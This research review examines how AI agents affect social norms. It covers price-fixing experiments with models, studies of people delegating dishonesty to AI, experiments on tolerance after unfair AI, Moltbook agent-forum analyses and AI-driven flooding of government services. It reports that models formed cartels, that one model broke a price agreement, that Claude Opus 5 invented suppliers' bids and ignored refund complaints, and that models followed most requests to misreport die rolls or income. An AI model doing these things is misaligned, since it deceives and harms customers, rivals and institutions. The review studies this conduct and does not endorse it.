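Agents that can exchange messages have more ways to collude. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation in which different models operate competing vending machines. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models, so the tendency to collude doesn't simply grow with each new model.

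A cartel also depends on its members keeping their promises. Reece (2026) relays a TechCrunch account of a later contest in which the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its price to $2.14 once the others had agreed. This saved customers a cent, but an agent that breaks promises to rivals may also break promises to customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes another run in which Claude Opus 5 invented suppliers' bids, broke deals with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

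These contests put models under stronger pressure than a normal business instruction does. Each model's goal was to make more money than the others, so hurting a rival was as useful as earning more. The contests also mixed different models in each round, so it is difficult to tell whether a model's behavior came from its own training or from the rivals it faced.

### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied pricing software outside the laboratory, at German petrol stations. Stations didn't disclose whether they used the software, so the economists inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Profit margins rose after apparent adoption at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without any. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted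 the software.

This pattern suggests that the software reduced competition. If it had merely helped stations judge what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. But the economists could not be certain which stations used the software, and stations chose whether to adopt it, so adopters may have differed from the rest in other ways. The software was also much simpler than a language model. The study therefore supports the general concern about automated pricing but does not show that today's AI agents have raised prices in any real market. Hadfield and Koh note one proposed explanation for such results, that simple learning programs stop trying some strategies too early to learn that undercutting would be profitable. Language models can reach high prices without that kind of training, so they may need a different remedy.

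### Agents that trade work and votes

In all the pricing experiments, researchers chose in advance who would sell and what counted as profit. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested whether agents would develop economic relationships without assigned roles such as buyer or seller. They ran 24 small simulated worlds for 25 days, each with six agents using GPT or DeepSeek models.

Each agent started with 38 units of energy, which also served as money. It lost 3 units a day and a little more each time it used its model, and it dropped out if its energy reached zero. Agents could create energy only by solving one of three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 or 34 units. They could also send messages, give energy to one another and elect a leader. Their instructions didn't tell them to be fair, keep promises or cooperate.

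In the main experiment, the elected leader handed out the puzzles in six worlds. In the other six, the agents held the same elections, but a program assigned the puzzles at random. Across the 12 worlds, agents made 86 transfers of energy, some of them loans, though two worlds had none. Of the 34 transfers to agents that had too little energy for the next day's charge, 32 gave the recipient enough to cover it.

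Agents traded favours for votes only where the leader had something to give. In the six worlds with a powerful leader, they made ten promises of access to work, kept four of them, and exchanged a vote for access three times. They did neither in the six worlds with a powerless leader. Powerful leaders also gave themselves more of the work, and inequality in work and energy was higher. But there were fewer days when no one received a puzzle, and the longest period that an agent went without work was shorter.

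In four further worlds, running out of energy had no consequences, so the agents' survival no longer depended on work. Transfers almost disappeared, but the agents kept competing for control of the work. They made 36 promises of access to it and exchanged votes for access five times.

These results only partly show whether agents create their own institutions. The agents worked out loans and vote trading for themselves, but Zhang and Shang supplied the elections, the office of leader and the means of transferring energy. Vote trading was also rare. The experiment shows that some agents bought votes when no rule forbade it, but not that they would break a law against it.

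The evidence that trade requires work is weaker. The researchers ran only one world without puzzles, and its agents sent 83 messages but transferred nothing. A single world makes it hard to tell a general pattern from chance, particularly since two worlds with work had no transfers either.

### Four AI-run advertising agencies

By October 2026, American campaigns and their supporters had reportedly spent more than $137 million on midterm election ads containing AI-generated material, but people still made most decisions about strategy and budgets. *Building a fully automated political ads agency* (Bohrnsen, 2026) describes a trial that let AI make those decisions. Free Systems, a newsletter on AI and politics, set up four agencies using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot. Each agency had $100 a week to win subscribers through Instagram.

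In each agency, an AI boss read the newsletter's archive, commissioned ideas and divided the budget. An art director checked the drafts against the original articles, an artist produced the images, and a critic asked for revisions. An analyst then studied the results so the agency could improve the next week's advertisements.

Over four weeks, the agencies produced 79 advertisements, which people viewed more than 27,000 times, and won just over 100 subscribers. In the last week, they won nearly three times as many subscribers as in the first, at less than half the cost per subscriber. But if they spent their full budgets, a subscriber still cost up to $14, while Free Systems had told them a subscriber was worth about $1.

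The trial shows that AI agents can run a small political advertising campaign, but it doesn't establish how much they learned. Free Systems dropped the Moonshot agency after two weeks because of its poor results, and removing it would lower the average cost even if the other three had not improved. The trial had no human agency with the same budget for comparison, and Instagram's software helps decide who sees an advertisement. The agencies were promoting political research, whereas a candidate's campaign would have a much stronger motive to mislead.

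Meta barred eight of the advertisements, about one in ten, for breaking its rules. This is a warning sign, but it does not measure dishonesty, because platforms forbid many things besides false claims and Meta's systems make mistakes. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that Meta blamed errors in its systems for restrictions that autumn on the campaign of Brazil's president, a protest coalition and a candidate for the US Senate. A fair test of whether commercial pressure made the agencies less honest would compare the accuracy of their first and last advertisements.

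### From one agent's cheating to a market's

A developer can test how often an agent cheats when it works alone on a set task. But when agents compete in a market, they could cheat more or less often than the average of their rates in those tests.

Testing each model alone can't show how common cheating will be in a market, partly because the test has no customers who could switch models in response to cheating. Suppose half of a market's sales go through a model that cheats in 1% of deals and half through one that cheats in 50%. About 26% of all deals then involve cheating. If cheating attracts customers and the second model's share of sales grows to 80%, the figure rises to about 40%, although neither model has changed. If customers discover the cheating and leave, so that the second model's share falls to 10%, the figure drops to about 6%.

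An agent may also behave differently depending on its rivals. In one version of their experiment, Fish and colleagues paired an agent that had the first prompt with one that had the second. The first agent charged less than it did when its rival had the same prompt. The second agent set lower prices and earned more, so a merchant whose rival used the first prompt would have a reason to choose the second. Competition could therefore undo some of the collusion that appears when both agents have the same prompt.

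Some harms can't appear in a test of one agent. A single seller has nobody to fix prices with, and a single player in the naming game can't show collective bias. Other harms need only one offender. If 100 agents each had an independent 1% chance of sending a regulator a false report about a competitor, the chance of at least one false report would be about 63%.

Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent's value to a firm can depend on which agents other firms have bought. A developer could profit by selling competing firms agents that are good at keeping prices high together, without the firms needing to contact one another. In negotiations, each side may prefer an agent that bargains harder than it would itself. If everyone chooses such an agent, deals that would have benefited both sides may fall through.

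## Experiments on people who delegate to AI or deal with it

People choose their agents and write their instructions, so a market full of hard-bargaining or dishonest agents reflects human decisions as well as software. A norm of honesty or fairness can survive much bad behaviour by machines if people still follow it and expect others to. Several teams have tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them, and whether dealing with machines changes how people treat one another.

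### Four ways to report a die roll

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. A participant sees ten die rolls in private and reports each one, earning one US cent per point reported, whatever the die showed. An honest participant earns 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a six earns 60.

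The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them after instructing it in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine: accurate, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
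| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the three machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort at seeing themselves as liars, which keeps many honest even when lying pays. People who write rules have to enter something like "if the die shows one, report six", which is hard to call anything but a lie. Those who turn a dial towards profit only state a respectable-sounding goal and leave the machine to work out the method, so they can tell themselves afterwards that they didn't know what it would do. That may be mostly an excuse, because when the researchers asked a separate group what a machine trained on each set of examples would report, the most common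 answer was correct for every set.

The explanation fits the honesty rates, but the researchers have no direct evidence for it. They also asked participants about their moral feelings and found no clear pattern. Even so, the result matters for commercial agents, because instructions like "make $1 million" and "get a good deal" are much more like the dial than the rules.

### Requests that people refuse and models carry out

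People usually instruct today's agents in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine to report die rolls on their behalf. By the writers' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same share as with rules. Participants asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans. Unlike the dial, written instructions therefore did not make people more willing to cheat, although people can still write vague instructions.

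The difference in compliance between human and AI agents was larger. Another 975 people acted as the human agents, with a financial incentive to follow their instructions. Across this study and a later one on tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

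About 15 in every 100 instructions asked for full cheating. Human agents would carry out roughly four to six of these, while a model with a 98% compliance rate would carry out nearly all 15. Cheating can more than double even if people are no more willing to ask for it. Clerks and junior staff who refuse dishonest requests limit cheating, and their employer may not notice this until software replaces them.

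In the tax study, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. They owed a 35% tax on the amount they declared, which went to the Red Cross. The models were more reluctant here but still carried out about 60% of requests to declare nothing. This time people asked for slightly more dishonesty from machines than from human agents. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

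Köbis and colleagues also added warnings to the models' prompts. A flat ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's own message, worked best. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective, though it would be far easier to use across many tasks. Developers have since replaced all four models, so these compliance rates are weak evidence about current ones. The results for the dial should stay relevant longer because they depend on people's choices, not on any language model.

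People who delegate can also get dishonest results by picking a dishonest agent. In a further experiment, participants chose between agents after seeing each agent's past die-roll reports. They preferred the dishonest ones, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. If buyers of commercial agents behave the same way, competition between developers would reward cheating, at least until the victims found out. After trying delegation, however, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

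### Unfair machines and tolerance of unfair people

Third-party punishment means punishing a wrongdoer when you were not the victim, as when a customer drops a supplier for ignoring a court order. In *AI-induced indifference*, Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2024) tested whether unfair treatment by an AI makes people less willing to punish wrongdoers in this way.

Each participant first received an unfair share of money or tasks and learned whether an AI or a person had chosen it. In a second, unrelated game, the participant could give up some of her reward to punish a person who had acted selfishly. Four experiments with 2,425 people in total gave the same result.

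| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair person | Punished after an unfair AI | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 18.7% | 11.7% | 7.0 |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 87.7% | 77.8% | 9.9 |
| 2b, a year after it | 521 | 84.4% | 74.2% | 10.2 |
| 3, with real rewards in the second game | 1,004 | 77.4% | 64.0% | 13.4 |

Punishment was much more common in the later experiments, probably because the researchers had added a fair player who gained when the selfish one lost. Some participants may therefore have wanted to reward the fair player more than to punish anyone. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between the columns to people blaming the AI less than they blamed a person for the same unfairness, and so feeling less urge to punish injustice afterwards.

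Because every participant had been treated unfairly, the gap has two possible explanations. An unfair AI may have made people more tolerant, or an unfair person may have made them angrier and readier to punish. Even if the second explanation is right and AI does not make people more tolerant, replacing an unfair official with equally unfair software would remove a source of anger that helps maintain the norm.

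Experiments 2a and 2b are in effect the team's own replication. The nearest independent test is *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025), which measured cooperation instead of punishment. In it, 4,171 Americans played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or a person, then ten more with a new partner who really was a person. The first partner was always a simple program, so only the description differed.

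People who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the next person. In the second of the two experiments, their odds of cooperating were 26% lower. If half of people would otherwise have cooperated, roughly 43% would do so after playing a supposed bot. The drop was larger in the first experiment, but participants there who had played a bot were also more likely to doubt that their new partner was human, which could explain part of the drop.

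Some of the programs played tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Participants whose first partner played this way cooperated more with the next person than those whose first partner chose at random. A reciprocating bot raised later cooperation about as much as a reciprocating "person" did, but people who knew they were playing a bot started from a lower level. A well-designed agent could therefore offset some of the harm, although in the second experiment this benefit had faded by the fifth round.

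### When a group needs enough punishers

Even a fall of 13 percentage points can matter a great deal where deterrence needs a minimum number of punishers, as in the boycott model.

Suppose ten people learn of a wrong and each decides independently whether to punish it. Each has a 77.4% chance of punishing it if a person has recently treated them unfairly and a 64.0% chance if an AI has, as in the third experiment on indifference. The table gives the chance that enough of the ten will act.

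| Punishers needed out of ten | After unfair people | After unfair AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 89% |
| 7 | 83% | 49% |
| 9 | 30% | 8% |

If seven of the ten people must punish, the group goes from usually punishing the wrongdoer to failing slightly more than half the time. The effect is large because the average number of punishers falls from just above seven to just below it. A group that needs only five is affected much less because it usually has more punishers than it needs. At the first experiment's rates of 18.7% and 11.7%, a group of ten would almost never include seven punishers, so the AI would make no practical difference.

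The calculation also assumes that all ten have had the same bad experience with an AI and that none of them influences the others. Real customers talk to each other, so one person's refusal might encourage the rest, or each might see that nobody else has acted and give up.

### Groups with a machine in them

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, studied how people cooperate when they share a task with a machine. They put 236 people into groups of three and added a program to each group as the fourth player. Some groups learned that this player was an AI, while others believed it was human. The groups played ten rounds of a public-goods game. Players had 100 tokens a round and saw the group's total contribution but not individual contributions.

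The label made no detectable difference. Contributions in the two sets of groups differed by less than half a token on average, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five. However, their analysis treated participants as independent even though the three people in each group were reacting to the same totals, so the true uncertainty is probably wider. It also made little difference whether the program gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average. Participants saw only the total, so they couldn't tell when the AI was the one giving less, and the rules gave them no way to punish it.

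People may cooperate less when they merely suspect that others are using AI. In Atella-Suri and Kube's *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (2026), participants who were not allowed to use AI played a single round of a public-goods game in groups of four. Those who knew that some of the others might use AI contributed an average of 7.39 of their 20 tokens, about 22% less than the 9.53 contributed by those who knew that nobody in their group could use it. The sample was small (161 people), and the difference was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test, which only checks for a change in the predicted direction.

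The possibility that others were using AI also lowered participants' estimate of what the rest of the group would consider an appropriate contribution, from 8.64 to 6.61 tokens, but it hardly changed their forecast of what the others would actually give. This is close to a small-scale erosion of the norm about how much to give. Whether the suspicion of AI is justified depends on the model. When the researchers asked each model for advice on the game 100 times, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing in 95 runs, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving everything in 54.

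Mutzner and colleagues may have found no such drop because their players could see the group's total instead of guessing. But contributions in their groups looked alike from the early rounds, so feedback can't fully explain the result. An AI player is also different from a person who may be taking an AI's advice. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* describes a related effect in pairs. Participants offered about 7% less in an ultimatum game when a language model decided for the other person, and they expected less kindness in return.

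Machines can also help groups. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020) describes an experiment with 1,024 people in 64 networks, where simple bots intervened in people's choice of partners. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% instead of declining as it usually does. Like the boycott model, this suggests that choosing partners matters a great deal. The bots did not need to be clever or generous. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, even a few bots that behaved randomly have improved coordination among people on a network.

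A platform that can steer people towards cooperative partners could also steer them towards whichever partners earn it the most money.

### Small stakes and short sessions

A typical participant could gain at most 25 cents by lying about every die roll. In the game with an AI-labelled player, all the tokens in a round were worth less than seven pence. Such games are still useful, and Köbis and colleagues cite research in which cheating on die rolls predicted fare-dodging and deceptive selling. But more people might obey a dishonest instruction for a large bonus or to keep their job, which would narrow the gap between human agents and machines.

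The sessions were also short. Harrell and Traeger's participants finished in about ten to thirteen minutes, so the "later" cooperation came only minutes after the game with the bot. Nobody has shown that indifference after an unfair AI decision lasts until the next day. Repeated exposure might deepen it, or people might learn to blame the company behind the software. The similar results from before and after ChatGPT's release suggest that greater public familiarity with AI does not remove the effect, but they don't track the same people over time.

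Most participants were strangers playing online. Harrell and Traeger recruited theirs through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, as did Mutzner and colleagues. Atella-Suri and Kube used the University of Bonn's participant pool. People in a workplace or a village know one another, gossip and have reputations to protect, which could either preserve a norm or spread its decline.

None of these researchers measured a lasting change in a community. They could do so by following a large employer that has AI assign shifts in some branches a year before others. If staff in the early branches became less willing to report unfair managers, and staff in the remaining branches did too a year later, this would be a workplace counterpart to the laboratory effect.

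## What agents did on a social network of their own

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It set the agents no task, whereas in a laboratory researchers decide what game the agents play and what they can win. Anyone could read the posts, so researchers could look for norms among agents outside an experiment. They reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they defined norms differently and partly because nobody could be sure which posts were the agents' own work.

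### How the forum worked

Moltbook copied Reddit, a discussion site where people post in topic-based communities and vote posts up or down. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how agents joined and used the site. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that operates an agent on its owner's computer. The owner gave the agent an instruction file from Moltbook, the agent registered with a single request to the site, and the owner confirmed the registration by email and a post on X. A timer called the heartbeat activated the agent every few hours at first, and every 30 minutes from 5 February. Each time, the agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook and worked through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

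Moltbook claimed more than 1.5 million agents by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026). Its homepage later claimed 2.8 million, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Most of them never posted or commented. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found only about 185,000 accounts that had done so by 6 October.

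Meta acquired Moltbook in March 2026, when activity was already falling. Weekly active accounts had peaked near 124,000 around the launch and later fell by more than 90 percent. In early October the site still received about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new accounts became active each day.

### How much of it was conversation

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examines whether agents were talking to one another or only reacting to the same posts. In Moltbook's first three and a half days, 93.5% of comments received no reply, and 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates.

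Several teams also measured reciprocity. When one agent had replied to another, reciprocity is the share of cases in which the second had also replied to the first. The table includes *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gives the most favourable account of social life on the site.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Posts | Comments | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 | 13,875 | 115,031 | 19.7% |
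| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 15,083 | 20,040 | 192,410 | About 1% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January–28 February | 148,335 | 1,044,201 | 3,156,286 | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | About 120,000 | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | 3.3% |

Holtz's figure is higher partly because he counted replies to comments, whereas Price and colleagues counted only comments on posts. Even so, all four figures are below the 30–60% that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite for human online communities. They also found that 91.4% of agents who posted never commented under their own posts, and that half of first comments arrived within a minute.

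Longer discussions were somewhat more like conversations. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments consisted entirely of direct replies to the post. They also found patterns familiar from human forums, such as a few posts attracting most of the comments and interest fading at a similar rate, but these can arise without agents responding to one another. Holtz likewise notes that short chains of contacts, like those linking most agents on Moltbook, also appear in networks that aren't social.

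Attention was extremely unequal. Price and colleagues found a Gini coefficient of 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received, where 0 means every account has the same amount and 1 means one account has everything. In the naming-game simulations, a few well-connected agents could overturn a convention, so such inequality might give some accounts power over norms. On Moltbook, however, attention did not seem to bring lasting influence. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that the most prominent agents changed from day to day.

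### Complaints without penalties

Feng and colleagues counted a norm wherever a community's posts followed a recurring pattern. They took 189 communities with at least 100 posts each, grouped similar posts with software, and used an OpenAI model to classify whether the most typical posts in each group showed a clear norm. The model identified a clear norm in 406 of the 861 groups, and 130 of the communities had at least one.

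This definition includes patterns that nobody upholds. More than half of the posts in the data were lines of code for creating and trading digital tokens under a scheme called mbc-20. These posts looked alike because the scheme required a fixed format, so their similarity doesn't show that agents would have disapproved of posts that looked different.

Some agents objected to the token posts, and Feng and colleagues counted these objections as enforcement. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, they found 886 posts that discussed the scheme in ordinary language, and 305 of them complained about it. Some complaints came from communities that had received no token posts themselves. These complaints resemble third-party punishment, though the agents may have seen the same spam in their general feeds. There were roughly 600,000 token posts, or about 2,000 for every complaint, but the researchers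 did not count complaints made elsewhere.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for comments in which agents enforced norms. They searched 39,026 posts for terms such as "run", "must" and "how to", and flagged 18.4% as posts that might prompt another agent to act. They counted a comment as enforcement if it contained a warning such as "unsafe" or "against rules". Such comments were more common under the flagged posts than under other posts.

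The result is suggestive, but searching for listed words doesn't distinguish a dangerous instruction from a harmless one, or a warning from a comment that calls something "not risky". Replies to instructions may also contain words like "unsafe" because many instructions concern computer security. The data contained only 5,712 comments, about one for every seven posts, while Holtz found more than eight per post.

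Zerhoudi and colleagues focused on whether the site's own tools discouraged bad behaviour, and found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. Agents cast only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. The ten accounts that software judged to have posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

These findings conflict less than the papers' conclusions do. Agents sometimes expressed disapproval in words, but they almost never used the one penalty available to them. Zerhoudi and colleagues overstate their conclusion if a complaint counts as enforcement, and Feng and colleagues overstate theirs if enforcement has to penalize the offender.

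### Whether a rebuke changed anything

Disapproval can uphold a norm only if it affects what someone does next. Feng and colleagues counted complaints but did not test whether the accounts posting tokens stopped afterward. Manik and Wang had no record of whether agents followed the instructions they read or heeded the warnings.

Li, Li and Zhou tested whether votes changed what agents wrote. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten and identified the three most and three least popular posts in each group. If agents learned from votes, the next ten posts should have been more like the popular ones and less like the unpopular ones. On average, they weren't, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Agents' writing also didn't become more like a post after they commented on it.

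This is good evidence that agents did not adapt to popularity, but weaker evidence that they did not adapt to rebukes. Downvotes were so rare that the least popular posts had usually been ignored rather than downvoted. Many agents may also never have seen the responses to their posts. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the heartbeat checklist didn't include checking for replies until about 1 March, after Li, Li and Zhou had published their results.

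Feng and colleagues nevertheless report that agents responded strongly to social rewards. Among the agents with the highest reputation scores, about 60% of posts came after the agent's most upvoted one. But an agent that ignored its votes would also have 60% of its posts after its most popular one if that happened to be its 40th out of 100. Agents' posts also matched their profiles less closely after their most popular post, but that match was already weakening over time among agents in general, and the researchers had no comparison group to separate the two effects. The test with shuffled votes is more convincing than either of these findings.

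Moltbook's instructions more clearly influenced what agents did, even in patterns that might look like customs. The phrase "my human" appeared in about 9% of messages in Holtz's data, and the site's instruction file suggested that agents share something they had helped "your human" with. The file's posting examples named only one community, "general", and 63.4% of posts went there.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after six changes to the instructions and concluded that firm limits worked while advice did not, but some of the evidence is less clear. After Moltbook told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in "general", such posts fell by 83%, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so other posts must have fallen by nearly as much. After Moltbook limited agents to 20 comments on their first day, the average number of first-day comments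 fell from about 29 to 0.4. The limit alone can't explain such a low average, so the newcomers had probably changed too. The flood of token posts peaked the next day, and many new accounts may have joined only to post tokens.

### Who was writing

All these findings depend on whether the agents were acting on their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites two investigations that cast doubt on whether they were. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that a security flaw let humans post as any agent.

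Zerhoudi and colleagues seem to contradict Wiz, since nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts in their data were linked to only one agent. But they could check only agents with a linked X account, and one person can open many X accounts. About 71% of the X accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that nobody was running large groups of agents, but Li found that four Moltbook accounts wrote about 32% of comments in the early data, nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. This suggests coordination, although the comments varied enough that more than one person may have been involved.

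Li tried to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it now and then makes the intervals irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average, and treated a value below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a value above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5, 54.8% were above 1, and the rest were in between.

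He also traced six widely reported phenomena, including claims of consciousness, manifestos against humanity and a religion based on crustaceans. None first appeared in a post from an account his method classed as autonomous. This is a good reason to doubt that agents invented them independently, but the method is too unreliable to show that people invented them.

The heartbeat changed during Li's two-week study. An agent that posted exactly every four hours from 28 January to 4 February, then every half hour until 10 February, would have an average gap of about one hour between posts, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 hours. It would score 1.2 and count as human-influenced even if no human had influenced it.

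Irregular timing can also be a sign of automation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active persistent accounts, but many of these accounts left less than a minute between actions, and one had a typical gap of 0.012 seconds. They concluded that these accounts were run by scripts that worked in bursts.

Li also checks this using a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after Moltbook reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as evidence that people were running those accounts. But he also attributes a rise in regular posting over the following days to autonomous agents resuming without manual help, and the two explanations can't both be right. Price and colleagues were more cautious, concluding that researchers could not distinguish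 human prompting from autonomy using public records alone.

### Instructions and shared models

People can steer an agent without writing its posts or disturbing their timing. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces instruction files for agents on Moltbook. One contains instructions to express opinions, start conversations and act without waiting for human input, while another contains an instruction to keep no memory between sessions. An agent with the first file might look more independent, but only because a person had told it to behave that way.

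Some owners remained involved for months. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Owners whose agents kept producing unusual posts tended to give them distinctive material and change it when the posts became repetitive. An agent's apparent personality can therefore come partly from its owner's continuing work. These owners may not be typical, because the researchers sought out unusual agents.

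Using the same language model can also make agents look as if they have influenced one another. If a thousand agents post the same warning, each may be posting what its model would have written anyway. Researchers usually can't check whether agents share a model, because only 1.5% of the agents studied by Zerhoudi and colleagues named theirs. Of those, 89% named Claude.

This makes gradual changes hard to interpret. Lai and colleagues followed agents for nearly five months and found that each agent's posts became less varied and that different agents' posts became slightly more alike. Li, Li and Zhou found no such convergence in the first weeks. The later similarity could come from agents imitating one another, or from shared models or instructions. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes research in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training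 data, which would make them more alike without imitation.

Later forums may have the same problem. In August 2026, the writer Howard Rheingold shared the front page of 1F916, a forum for AI agents with no accounts or logins (Rheingold (2026)). According to the page, nothing stopped human visitors from posting by hand.

Researchers could run a more reliable test with agents whose models and instructions they knew. They could rebuke a random selection of the agents that broke a rule, confirm that those agents had read the rebuke, and compare their later behavior with that of the rule-breakers they had not rebuked.

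### Why the findings say little about people

Even strong evidence of norms among agents would not show that people's norms had changed. Language models learn from human writing, so agents on a site modelled on Reddit may behave like Reddit users without people's reasons for following rules, such as the risk of losing friends, customers or a job. A Moltbook agent that broke a norm risked little more than a low score.

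Moltbook offers some evidence about the people who owned the agents. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners, who were often curious to see what their agents would do. Other owners apparently saw a chance to advertise. Li reports that the share of promotional posts rose from 21% just before the shutdown to 28% afterwards, and suggests that owners with something to sell were the quickest to reconnect their agents. This evidence doesn't show whether owners became more tolerant of spam, or less willing to object to misconduct, in their dealings with other people.

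## Case reports from courts, agencies and public consultations

The agents on Moltbook wrote mostly for one another, but people also use AI to write to courts, benefit offices and local councils. By 2026, officials in many countries were reporting more submissions, or much longer ones, and blaming AI. These reports are valuable because they come from real institutions, but officials usually can't tell how many of the submissions people would have written without AI.

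### More requests and longer ones

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service. The flooding is quantitative if a council receives twice as many objections to a housing plan, and qualitative if it receives the same number but each grows from two pages to forty. The distinction affects the remedy, since limiting each person to one objection doesn't limit its length.

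The researchers use "agent" broadly to include ordinary chatbots, because most can now search the web. A case therefore counts even if a tenant has ChatGPT draft a complaint and then sends it herself, whereas a product like Muse or Dots could do both.

Scholars of public administration divide the effort of dealing with a public office into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a benefit exists and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs come from filling in forms, finding documents and meeting deadlines. Psychological costs are the strain of the process, such as having to explain a disability repeatedly to officials who haven't read the file. A language model can explain the rules in plain words and write the letter. An agent could also track deadlines and follow up on late replies, so that the person only has to step in to make decisions.

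People tend to file more requests and appeals when filing becomes easier. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%. AI could make filing much easier still. A writer in Computer Weekly estimated that, with one click and for about 12p, an agent could have appealed the writer's council tax band, which determines how much a British household pays its local council.

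Suppose a successful appeal would save a household £200 and the chance of success is 10%, so that an appeal is worth £20 on average. Someone who would have to give up an evening she values at £40 won't appeal. If appealing costs her 12p instead, she will, and so will a neighbour with a one in 500 chance, whose appeal is worth 40p on average. Cheap appeals therefore bring in people with good cases who used to give up, as well as people with almost no case.

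Firms have an even stronger reason to file. Claims management companies pursue compensation for delayed flights or injuries for customers in return for a share of the proceeds, and they have long submitted claims in bulk from templates. If a firm keeps a quarter of a £100 payment and wins half the time, it earns an average of £12.50 per claim. It loses £7.50 per claim if the work takes £20 of staff time, but makes £11.50 if software does it for £1. Unlike a single householder, the firm can then advertise for thousands more customers. Schmitz and colleagues note that companies already advertise AI services of this kind.

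### How researchers found 84 cases

Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries, including Brazil, Estonia, Japan and the United States, and 13 areas of government, from benefits and tax to public consultations. A language model with web access suggested 2,288 services that might have a problem. Models then researched the candidates over several rounds, and Schmitz checked the results. A service had to meet three conditions to enter the dataset:

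1. There was a plausible and specific way for AI to make requests easier, such as drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
2. An official statement or another good source showed a change in demand that fitted this explanation. Rising numbers alone were not enough.
3. A government source or a reputable outside source attributed the change to the public's use of AI.

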